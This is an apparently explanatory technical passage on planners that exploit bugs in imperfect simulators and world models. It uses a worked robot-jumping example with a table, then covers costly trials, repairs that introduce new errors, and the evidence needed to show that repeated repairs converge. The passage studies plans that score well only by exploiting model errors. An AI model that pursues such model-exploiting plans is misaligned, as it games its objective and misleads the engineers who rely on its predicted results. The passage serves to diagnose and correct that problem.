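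Suppose the jumping robot's simulator has five bugs, each covering 0.1% of the knee angles. They produce predicted jumps of 300, 200, 120, 80 and 50 centimetres. A real robot jumps 20 centimetres at any of the angles with bugs and 40 at the best angle. The engineers draw 3,000 angles uniformly, try the one with the highest predicted jump on the real robot, and fully repair the highest-scoring bug before searching again. The table gives averages over many searches at each stage.

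| Bugs repaired | Base rate | Returned plans that are faulty | Predicted jump (cm) | True jump (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 295 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.4% | over 99.9% | 196 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 118 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 78 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 95% | 50 | 21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After each repair, the search moves to the bug that produces the next-highest predicted jump. Four repairs reduce the base rate of bugs by 80% and the average overestimate from 275 centimetres to about 29, yet the robot jumps barely higher. Almost all the real improvement comes with the last repair. Engineers would see steady progress if they tracked the gap between predicted and true jumps, but they might give up after the fourth repair if they tracked only the true jumps.

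Incomplete repairs make this worse. If the engineers corrected 90% of each bug region, the remaining parts would cover 0.05% of the angles and still supply 78% of the returned plans.

The example assumes that every bug needs its own repair. One correction can remove many faulty plans if they share a cause, as Tian and colleagues' corrected labels did on Wall. The number of repair rounds depends on how many separate causes produce scores higher than that of the best plan that doesn't exploit a bug, which engineers rarely know in advance.

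### Trials that are costly or dangerous

Each real attempt in Rollback occupies the robot and needs a manual reset. A plan that exploits a bug can also be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because the planner can't accurately predict the plan's effects. In a real plant, running Boney and colleagues' faulty reactor plan to collect corrective data could trigger a shutdown. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give near-failure driving as another case where engineers can't easily collect more data.

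Engineers can reduce the danger by stopping a trial early. Ross and Bagnell did this in the hovering tests, ending a training run when the helicopter drifted too far from its target state. Engineers can also catch some dangerous plans without physical damage by testing them first in a slower, more accurate simulator.

### Repairs that create new errors

Retraining a network to correct one prediction can change others that were right. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that retraining the model on 100,000 answers to evenly spread questions raised its error from 0.0377 to 0.0428. Using RENEW's targeted questions instead lowered the error to 0.0257. They suggest that retraining on the evenly spread questions overwrote correct predictions with updates from inaccurate imagined transitions.

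Training on too much data from the states the planner visits can also make the model less accurate elsewhere. If the model underestimates a good plan that the search no longer tries, the planner's visits provide no data to correct the error. Ross and Bagnell therefore reserve half of each batch for exploration data. Guo and colleagues keep the original robot recordings in the training data to prevent overfitting to the few new ones.

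Repairs that introduce new bugs can greatly increase the number of repairs needed. Suppose a simulator starts with five bugs that let a plan score above the best honest plan, and each repair removes one. If each repair also creates an average of 0.5 new bugs of this kind, removing them all takes ten repairs on average. With 0.9 new bugs per repair it takes 50, and with more than one, the number of bugs tends to grow.

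### What would show convergence

Stable prediction accuracy isn't enough to show that the repairs worked. In *CoMAP* (2026), which trains language-model agents and their world model together, the world model's accuracy levelled off early while the agent kept improving. A changing agent can still move into states where the world model is wrong. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, warns that training both together may be unstable and finds little evidence for the approach beyond web agents.

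To show that the repairs converge, engineers would have to run new searches after every repair, execute the returned plans, and find that the share of faulty plans falls close to zero and stays there over several rounds. The true return should also rise to a stable level, and a fixed set of ordinary plans should show no new errors. Ross and Bagnell's performance guarantee extends from the best policy to the last one only if the states and actions that successive policies visit stabilize, so engineers should check that too.

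The searches must be as strong as those the engineers will later use. In the five-bug example, after four repairs, a search over 100 angles returns a faulty plan 9.5% of the time, while a search over 3,000 does so 95% of the time. There must also be enough searches. If 30 independent searches return no faulty plan, the true rate could still be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 searches with no faulty plan.

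*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversed rankings are almost unavoidable, so some will probably remain even then, and a realistic goal is to make them too small to matter. Experiments on current video models have run far too few rounds of repair to test this, with one in WoVR and two in World-VLA-Loop. Ross and Bagnell ran up to 100 rounds on their simulated helicopter, but they reported how well it flew, not the share of policies that exploited the model.
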